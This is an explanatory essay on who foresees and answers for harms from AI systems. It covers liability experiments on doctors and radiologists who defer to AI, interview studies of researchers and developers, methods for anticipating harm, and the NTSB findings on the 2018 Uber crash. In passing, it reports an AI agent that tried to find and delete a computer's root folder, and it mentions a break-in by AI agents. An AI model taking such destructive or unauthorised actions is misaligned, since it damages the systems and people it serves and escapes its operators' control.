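A radiologist who knows about these verdicts has a reason to follow the AI system's alarms. Grayson Baird, another member of the team, told Penn State that this leads to follow-up tests, which cause patients anxiety and discomfort and make healthcare more expensive. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm can be sued over a missed bleed, while accepting a false alarm usually leads to another test. The verdicts therefore encourage radiologists to report too many abnormalities more than to trust an AI system that finds nothing.

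The same pressure exists in treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose.

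Among doctors who gave the same dose, those who followed the AI system's recommendation scored about 1.2 points higher than those who went against it. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the system had recommended it and 4.55 if it had recommended the high dose. Those who gave the high dose scored 5.09 if the system had recommended it and 3.87 if it had not. A doctor who received unusual advice gained no protection by rejecting it and giving the standard dose.

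Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All three groups judged rejecting standard advice less reasonable than accepting it, and none distinguished significantly between accepting and rejecting unusual advice.

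Tacconelli and colleagues see this as confirming that the pattern is stable over time. The effect is in the same direction but much smaller, with the AI system's support making a difference of only about 0.4 points among Americans. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed. Either way, the incentive to defer may be weaker than the original experiment suggested.

All these experiments also begin after the harm has happened, whereas a doctor deciding what to do has to consider how likely harm is. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident that the AI system is wrong should still overrule it if the risk to the patient is great enough. Following a system that is usually right may also be good for patients, but it does harm when it leads people to ignore good reasons to disagree.

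People who supervise machines can be blamed whether the machine is right or wrong. Observers blamed the driver for not stepping in when the car failed, and jurors blamed the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI system when it was right. Those assigning blame knew the outcome, but the driver and the radiologist had to act without knowing whether the machine was right.

The loan officer is in a similar position, but only one of her possible mistakes is easy to see. If she overrules the model and the borrower defaults, the bank has a record of her decision and of the loss. If she wrongly confirms a refusal, the applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank may never discover the mistake. She therefore has good reason to follow the model even when she suspects it is wrong.

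The radiology experiments suggest that the officer would be blamed less if she recorded her own view before seeing the model's score. This might also help applicants, because the score could not influence her first judgement. But the mock jurors only judged a description of the radiologist's work. In both versions the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same injury, so the experiment does not show that reading a scan twice prevents mistakes. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI system misses the abnormality too. Reading twice may also take longer, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, and an officer with six minutes for each file has little time for a separate judgement.

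## What AI researchers and developers foresee

The loan officer sees one file at a time and could easily miss that the bank is refusing recent immigrants as a group. The people who built the model and connected it to the bank's data had a better chance of foreseeing this, and there are three possible reasons they did not prevent it. Perhaps nobody could have known about it until the bank began using the model. Perhaps a test on applicants without a credit history would have revealed it, but nobody ran one. Or perhaps an engineer noticed the zeros in the empty fields and assumed they were somebody else's problem.

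The reason a company failed to foresee a harm matters for both blame and prevention. If nobody could have known, the company can only watch for problems after release and fix them quickly. If nobody looked, the company may be to blame for not knowing, and a rule that requires testing could help. If someone knew, more testing would add little. The company would have to make someone responsible for the problem and make it safe to report.

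### Merton's five causes and Collingridge's dilemma

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed five causes of unanticipated consequences. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- Ignorance: people lack knowledge or experience, or have not investigated carefully enough.
- Error: they analyse or interpret the problem wrongly.
- "Imperious immediacy of interest": they care so much about an immediate result that they do not consider what else might follow.
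- Basic values: they feel that their values require the action, so they do not consider its further consequences.
- Self-defeating prediction: the prediction itself changes the situation, so it turns out to be wrong.

Ignorance could mean that the vendor had no way of knowing about the zeros or that it never checked. Immediate interest and basic values help explain why people don't check. The vendor may have had a launch date to meet, or may have been convinced that automated lending is fairer.

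Merton wrote about unanticipated consequences, but most researchers now speak of unintended ones. The newer term also covers harms that people expected and accepted, so a company can truthfully call a harm unintended even if its engineers predicted it. Do and colleagues cite Parvin and Pollock's argument that the term helps people disown consequences they could easily have foreseen.

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes David Collingridge, who made the best-known argument that some harms are unforeseeable. He argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life but cannot predict its effects on society. By the time they can see the effects, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. For example, a vendor that sells a lending model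 to banks can easily change it before the first sale but does not know how banks will use it. Once several banks have organised their lending around the model, its wrongful loan refusals may be obvious, but replacing it will take months.

The dilemma applies better to some harms than to others. Nobody could have predicted how automated lending would change where immigrants choose to live, but the vendor could have tested how its model handles an empty field.

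### Academic researchers

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities. Half were professors, and the rest were PhD students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI, and all did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the public.

All 20 researchers interviewed said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen unintended consequences of their own work, though the interviewers counted good effects as well as bad. Yet none looked for such consequences as a regular part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none. They mostly thought about unintended consequences when a grant application, an ethics form or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. One researcher helped put a prototype online, expecting little interest, and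 the public submitted more than a million inputs that exposed its weaknesses.

The researchers said harms were hard to foresee because they had no established method and were under pressure to publish quickly. Many also lacked experience or had few colleagues from other backgrounds who might have noticed different problems. One new professor felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". A language researcher said predicting what could go wrong was extremely difficult without seeing a system in real use, which is close to Collingridge's point.

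Researchers disagreed about whose job it was to foresee harm. Some thought that people who create a technology are responsible for its effects. Others felt that they could not control how people used their work, or that it was too far from a finished product to do much harm. Several relied on their university's ethics board, although US federal rules bar these boards from reviewing a project's effects on society. PhD students trusted their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors believed that students had learned to do this in ethics courses, so each group had a reason to leave the task to the other.

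These answers mostly suggest that the researchers didn't look for unintended consequences. The interviews may understate the problem, because the invitation said that the project aimed to help researchers anticipate such consequences, and people who thought this a waste of time could ignore it. It is also more comfortable to tell an interviewer that you lacked time and guidance than that you lacked interest.

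### What authors wrote when a conference required it

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers. The statements averaged 169 words. For about 10% of papers, authors in effect declined to give a statement, which the conference allowed if they thought the question did not apply to their work. The share was a quarter for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications.

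The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The developers of a general-purpose model could therefore foresee quite a lot about its effects when they gave people time to study them.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 statements in random order and recorded what each one covered. Their figures count benefits and harms together, so an author who promised better privacy counts the same as one who feared more surveillance.

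| Topic | Share of statements | Example of what authors wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Faster training saves time, money or other resources |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Genetic risk scores work better for people of European ancestry |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Self-driving cars need systems that do not fail easily |
| Privacy | 19% | Cheaper devices could make surveillance worse |
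| Environment | 10% | Less computation means lower carbon emissions |
| Work | 6% | Automation could replace community health workers |
| Media | 6% | People could use an image tool to spread misinformation |

About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but many of these only named a field such as healthcare. A few named specific groups, such as people with the language disorder aphasia or artists who produce visual effects by hand. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might appear, usually only as "immediate" or "long-term". Some authors warned of "bias" without making clear whether they meant a statistical error or discrimination against people.

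Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that in 9% of the statements, authors ruled out foreseeable or harmful consequences because their work was theoretical. In another 10%, authors called their work theoretical but still described possible or indirect consequences, so foresight was possible even for abstract work. When authors recommended ways to reduce harm, they did not always say who should act. They named someone, such as the companies that use the technology, policymakers or other researchers, in about a quarter of all statements, and only some authors took on a task themselves.

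Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of the statements before the conference and suggested that people often fail to anticipate harm because of a "failure of imagination", the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's term for overly simple visions of the future. Some authors considered only benefits to companies or governments, or thought of harm only as war or mass disaster. Others assumed that any technical improvement was good for society. People who are affected by a system but never use it are especially easy to forget, such as an academic whom students rate on a website. New uses for a tool are also easy to overlook. Developers built software to tell whether product reviews were positive or negative, and people later used such software to predict suicidal intent.

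Boyarskaya and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and some of their examples do not fit it. One group of authors warned that engineers might deliberately use their algorithm in a harmful way. Another wrote that the benefits of their research far outweighed the risks. These authors had imagined a harm, but they considered it someone else's responsibility or acceptable given the benefits.

Most authors also spent little time imagining the consequences of their work. In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Nanayakkara and colleagues add that the conference announced the requirement when much of the research was already at a late stage.

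In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors, among other things, whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised by one page.

### People who build products and agents

Researchers in companies are closer to the products that reach the public, but they do not always know what those products will be. In the summer of 2023, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 people with industry research experience, most of them still at technology companies (*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, 2024). One said that non-disclosure agreements between teams kept researchers from learning whether a product team would adopt their work. Others said they lost control once a product team took over, and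 several concluded that the product team should be responsible for any harm.

A researcher may truthfully say that they could not have foreseen a public harm. But their ignorance may come from the way the company divides its work, and a colleague on another team may have the missing information. Sometimes the researcher has the information, but it is published too late. One researcher wrote a paper on the limitations of an AI model that describes images, but by the time the paper came out, the product team had already built the model into new features.

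Deng and colleagues also found strong evidence that the people they interviewed had not looked for possible harms. A computational biologist could think of only one, bioweapons, and was confident that the government would notice anyone making them. A researcher at a financial technology company relied on regulation and the company's lawyers and security engineers. When the interviewers asked them a structured set of questions, both identified ways people could accidentally misuse their work. Of the 25 participants, 23 confused harm to society with other ethical questions, such as how to protect people who take part in a study.

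Other participants had seen a problem and kept quiet. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm worried about misuse, especially by users under 18, but did not want to be "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited about the project. Another participant said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from telling managers about possible harms. One research group did write internal guidelines for facial recognition, but a development team that reported to a different manager ignored them.

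For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents on different product teams. The developers knew a lot about risks to their own products. Nineteen talked about inaccurate models, whose errors build up over many steps, and ten about agents damaging the systems they work with or exposing them to attack. One agent had tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the files on a computer. Developers prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its popularity with users or the company's compliance with the law. They paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses.

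Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of risks that came from another team's components or lay outside their own role. One called himself "the tech guy" and said that regulatory issues were not really his concern. Another had found that a tool from a different team made the agent vulnerable, but that team did not prioritize fixing it. Both developers knew about a risk but either lacked the authority to remove it or did not think that was their job.

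Lee and colleagues contrast the developers' priorities with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, who ranked privacy and the availability of jobs among their main concerns about AI. The contrast is less clear for privacy, because 14 of the developers worried that an agent would leak personal data or company secrets. All 35 developers worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues chose people who had already tried to reduce the risks of agents, so they may have been more aware of harm than most developers.

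People who work on the most advanced models can imagine large-scale harm. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. They agreed much less about how soon it might happen and how to govern it.

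Industry interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) also raised distant harms, including the conditions of people who mine metals for AI hardware with their bare hands and the effect of beauty filters on children. These interviewees and Field's researchers were talking about AI in general, while the IBM developers were talking about their own products, which may explain much of the difference in their answers. The difference also suggests that people can foresee a kind of harm without connecting it to their own work. For example, a vendor's engineer may worry about biased algorithms without considering how the loan model handles an empty field.

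### Harms that recent papers leave out

In recent papers, researchers still say little about many harms. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) reports that most papers in a sample on the security of language technology did not mention possible misuse, even though security research is largely about what attackers might do. Some authors said their work carried no risk, especially if they were proposing a defence. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) covers roughly 150 papers that used language models at a major conference on human-computer interaction. Three of these papers mentioned the risk of hate speech, and one mentioned harm to the environment.

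ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology, have required papers to include a section on limitations since late 2022. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 95 of the 15,944 papers accepted since then lacked a separate section. But authors can satisfy the rule by describing only technical weaknesses, so the high rate of compliance does not mean that they considered effects on the public.

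Authors may also leave out an effect because they do not consider it harmful. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent. About 31% of the practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. The sample came largely from university mailing lists and social media and does not represent either group as a whole. Better forecasting would not settle this disagreement, because a developer who thinks such training is acceptable has not failed to foresee anything.

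### What people knew privately

When a published statement omits a harm, its authors may not have thought of it, may have considered it unlikely, or may have decided not to mention it. In 2020, the NeurIPS organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but said they could reject papers on ethical grounds, which gave authors a reason to leave harms out. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that developers who did not emphasise job losses may still have been aware of them.

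A warning in a paper does not prove that its authors foresaw the harm while they could still have changed the work. In interviews by Deng and colleagues, sixteen participants said they began thinking about impact statements only when the deadline was near. A sentence about misuse may therefore reflect only brief thought at the end of a long project.

Interviews reveal more of what researchers privately know. The researcher with the face-swapping algorithm told interviewers something they had not told their manager. But people who have hidden a serious risk from a regulator or the public have good reason to hide it from an interviewer too, particularly one with ties to their employer. People may also misremember, either by believing they foresaw a problem they only recognized later or by forgetting a worry they once had. Interviews can show that some people knew of a risk and said nothing,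 but not how common this is.

They are even less useful for showing that a harm was unforeseeable, because people who never looked cannot say what they would have found. The biologist who could at first think only of bioweapons might have sincerely called any other misuse unforeseeable, but thought of one after only a few questions. To find out what the loan model's vendor knew, an investigator would need its test results, messages and meeting notes from before the first loan refusal.

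## Whether methods for anticipating harm work

A few structured questions helped some of Deng and colleagues' interviewees think of harms they had missed. Researchers and engineers have developed several methods for asking such questions more systematically. Most tests of these methods count how many harms people list, but a longer list may not be more accurate.

### Measuring foresight

Suppose the vendor of the bank's loan model predicts 40 harms before release. Over the next three years, a public database records 12 harms from the model, and the vendor had predicted 8 of them. Two figures describe how well the vendor did:

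- Share of predictions borne out: 8 / 40 = 20%
- Share of recorded harms foreseen: 8 / 12 = 67%

Statisticians call the first figure precision and the second recall. A vendor can raise recall by predicting almost everything. If it had listed 200 harms, including 11 of the 12 that occurred, its recall would be 92% but its precision only 5.5%.

Most studies report neither figure. It can take years for harms to appear, and researchers usually test their methods on invented systems or early prototypes. A good prediction can also lead people to prevent the harm it describes. If the vendor foresees the problem with the empty field and fixes it, nobody is wrongly refused for that reason, and the prediction counts as a false alarm.

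It is also hard to decide whether a prediction matches an event. "Some applicants may be treated unfairly" would match almost any complaint against a bank. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) compared 14 broad concerns about the use of personal data with 36 recorded incidents in education and employment, and 35 of the incidents fitted at least one concern. But a school or an employer could not have used so broad a list to work out what to fix.

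Incident records are incomplete too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) warns that reports favour sudden harms that attract lawsuits or media attention over slow or private ones, so a few hundred unpublicised loan refusals might never appear. If another 12 harms went unrecorded and the vendor had predicted 2 of them, its true precision would be 25% and its true recall 42%.

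### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have long had to find dangers before an accident happens. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) credits their methods with significantly reducing accidents in aerospace and medical devices, and proposes two of them for machine learning.

The first is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). At the bank, it could work like this:

1. List everything the system has to do, including filling in missing data.
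2. Ask how each step could fail. An empty field could become a zero.
3. Describe the effect, a wrongful refusal, and score its severity from 1 to 10. The bank might choose 8.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is. The bank might choose 6.
5. Ask how anyone would notice, and give a higher score the harder this is. The bank might choose 9.
6. Multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, here 8 × 6 × 9 = 432, and deal with the highest numbers first.

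The second method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses people want to avoid and the situations that could lead to them. Analysts diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask what would happen if someone took it wrongly, too late or not at all, and then look for reasons this might happen. At the bank, they might notice that the compliance unit approves the lending procedure but never receives refusal rates for different groups.

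Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to AI models that turn text into images for artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who worked on such models. Using FMEA, they found 22 possible failures in the preparation of training data alone, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. One failure that seemed to be new was that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove recently coined English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and so make the model less useful to artists from those groups.

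STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as responsible-AI staff telling the product team too late what to filter out. A method that examines only the model would miss these problems.

The researchers did the analysis themselves, and the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each application of a method. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the same people would have found as much by brainstorming for 12 hours.

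*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites some evidence from practice, a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study a service's reliability. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Counting real incidents comes closer to measuring recall than counting imagined failures does, but the cause of an incident is easier to find once it has happened. The pilot also concerned reliability, not discrimination or other harm to the public.

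### Asking users and the public

People who use a system or live with its effects may think of harms that its engineers would miss. Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked different groups with a stake in the news to write scenarios about the future effects of generative AI, then analysed the scenarios for harms, causes and possible remedies. The researchers found new themes, and the groups differed in the harms they expected and the remedies they suggested.

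A story can also show how one harm leads to another and what the people involved were trying to do. But the study compared groups of writers and did not compare stories with another method, so it is better evidence that it matters who is asked than that they should answer in stories.

A cheaper option is to ask many people for brief comments. In *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022), up to five online workers rated whether each of 745 algorithms from US government documents could harm society, and explained their answers. Software sorted the explanations into 53 topics, which the researchers combined into 21.

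One reviewer raised 3 topics on average, two together raised 5, and five together raised 8.7. In one case, an algorithm helped officials decide which factories to inspect. Reviewers pointed out that unnecessary closures could leave workers without jobs or health insurance and affect their mental health.

These figures overstate how many harms the crowd found, because the topics included "positive", "neutral" and subjects such as the environment. Only bias, privacy and harmful results were specific concerns about algorithms, and each extra reviewer added about 0.3 of these three topics. The reviewers rarely considered large changes to society, or whether anyone could understand how an algorithm reached its results. Barnett and Diakopoulos acknowledge that more topics may mean only more volume, and did not test the quality of the comments.

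### Language models that suggest harms

Language models can produce long lists of harms in minutes. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that starts with a description of a system and a list of ways it could go wrong. A language model suggests who might be affected, and the method then combines each group with each kind of error in a short, unfinished story. For example, a reader might imagine being an applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected and complete the sentence "you may be harmed because...".

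The researchers gave these stories about five invented systems, including one for loan applications, to 98 online workers and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They judged 93% of the 4,113 answers meaningful. In the loan case, the workers named 9 kinds of harm per affected group on average, GPT-3 named about 10, and the two together named nearly 14. The combined list drew on twice as many answers, so more answers from either source alone would probably have produced some of the increase.

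Nine responsible-AI professionals then brainstormed on their own before looking at the lists. All of them found plausible harms on the lists that they thought they would have missed, such as the effect of a refused loan on an applicant's mental health. But such a list starts from the error and describes its consequences. The vendor could learn from it that wrongful refusals are damaging without learning that an empty field causes them.

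*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that developers use while writing instructions for a language model. It compares the instructions with news reports in the AI Incident Database and displays a warning if many are similar. The developer can read the reports and open a diagram in which a language model suggests uses, then the people affected by each use, then the harms to them. The developer can edit, add or delete anything in the diagram.

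The researchers tested Farsight with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first listed harms from an email summariser without help. They then used the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide to examine another system, and finally listed harms from an article summariser on their own.

| Help received | Participants | Change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
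| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Simpler version of Farsight | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

The participants seem to have learned a way of thinking, since they no longer had the tool when they made the second list. At first, most thought about technical failures. Afterwards, more considered how people would use the system and who else it might affect. But they made both lists in the same session, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasted.

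Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated how likely and how severe each harm was. The average ratings did not change significantly, but the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The participants listed more harms, but with ratings this inconsistent it is hard to tell whether those harms were any more or less likely or severe.

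AI help may also be less useful for specialised systems. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without AI in ten workshops with 54 participants. The AI improved assessments of a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. The loan model may be more like the kidney system, because finding the zero requires knowledge of the bank's data.

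### Comparing predictions with incidents

None of these tests followed a system after release to see which predicted harms occurred. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database with 967 risks from research frameworks and with the risks that developers had described in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

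| Kind of risk or harm | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%), which together made up about half of the incidents. They rarely mentioned malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. One warning about it, that a video model "outputs realistic faces", was too vague to help anyone prevent a deepfake scam.

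The percentages show what each group paid attention to, not whether its predictions came true. Many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their warnings, most of which were copied from other models' documentation. The gap for social and economic harm does not prove that researchers worry too much, because, as Rao and colleagues point out, such harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news.

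*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a newer tool that warns about new products by ranking 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a product. A language model rated its choices above those of a simpler system in 86% of comparisons, and in 85% for products from the next twenty months. But the test measured the incidents' apparent relevance, not whether the products later caused similar harm. A language model also supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool, so it may mainly have learned to reproduce such models' ratings.

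### From a list to a safer design

Most of the studies test only the first of three tasks: naming a harm, judging its likelihood, and preventing it. An engineer who writes "some applicants may be wrongly refused" has named a harm. To judge its likelihood, the engineer has to find out how many applicants have an empty field and how often the model refuses them. To prevent it, someone has to change the model or send those applications to a loan officer without a score.

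Some of Farsight's users also suggested remedies without being asked, such as letting people appeal when a system removed their posts, and one said they would reconsider whether to build the feature at all. But these were ideas in a short study, and Farsight did not help users carry them out. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a way to explore remedies. A language model writes a story about a harm, then rewrites it as if certain measures were law, such as requiring news publishers to help readers identify AI-generated articles. The second story may reveal a weakness in the measure, but it cannot show what people would do.

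A long list can also make the most important risks harder to find. AHA! produced more than 800 answers per system on average, which would take nearly 14 hours to read at one minute each. One of the professionals worried that the main task would be finding the harms a team could act on.

Ranking harms can help if the scores are good, but multiplying scores, as FMEA does, can put a rare disaster below a common nuisance. A failure scored 10 for severity and 2 each for likelihood and detection gets 40 points, while one scored 4 on all three gets 64. A bank should therefore look at the most severe harms separately. It should also ask applicants to help set the scores, since an applicant may lose a home over a refusal that barely affects the bank. Buçinca and colleagues advise against leaving such value judgements to an automated system.

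Each serious risk also needs an owner with the authority to fix it. Lee and colleagues' interviews showed that an engineer without that authority may know about a risk and be unable to get it fixed. STPA makes it easier to choose an owner because its diagram shows who controls each part of the system. None of the studies tested whether ranking risks and assigning owners reduces harm. But if the bank made one engineer responsible for testing applications with empty fields, and let that engineer delay the launch, the zero would be much harder to overlook or leave to someone else.

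## What investigations and courts found in four cases

Emails, training records and data logs from before an accident can show who foresaw a harm and who could have prevented it. Investigators or courts have examined such records after a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, a fatal Tesla crash in 2019, a scandal over childcare benefits in the Netherlands, and a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026. Their purposes differed. An accident board tries to prevent future crashes, a criminal court decides whether a defendant is guilty, a civil jury can divide fault between several parties, and a parliamentary inquiry can criticise anyone, including parliament.

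### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and interior video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

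| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned a path around an unknown object | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Detected an imminent collision and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
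| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Took the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

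Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. It had also limited the software to about three quarters of the braking force the car could manage on that road. If that force could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the car gave her no warning when the delay began.

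According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she had instead been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

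The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided the crash in 17 and cut the car's speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly. Within nine months of Herzberg's death, Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority.

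#### What Uber knew

Uber had foreseen that pedestrians would cross away from crosswalks. It trained its operators for this with motorised dummies, and the operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians on the road. One part of the company was therefore preparing operators for a hazard that another part had left out of the software. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber also knew that operators used their phones despite its ban. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

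Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. To put more cars on the road, Uber then gave this task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have noticed a danger or reminded the driver to pay attention.

Five days before the crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller warned the company's executives and lawyers in an email that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). The recipients included the head of the self-driving division, Fortune (2018) reported. Miller also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

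Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's report, which lists 37 crashes and incidents in about eighteen months. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit Uber's car. The NTSB counted only cars in autonomous mode, but Miller may have included damage from ordinary driving. Five days is also a short time to reorganise a test programme, but Uber could have suspended testing while it considered the email, just as it suspended testing the day after Herzberg died.

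#### Findings and punishment

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, a decline in monitoring that typically sets in when a system rarely fails. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of this complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

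Prosecutors had cleared Uber before the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019. The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with the company before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately. NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video.

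Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She also had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). Vanian reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018) that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family eleven days after the crash, on terms their lawyer did not disclose.

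At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car alone. The NTSB's report supports the lawyer on this point, since it lists several tasks she had to do, including recording unusual events. But it also shows that she was not using the tablet before the crash.

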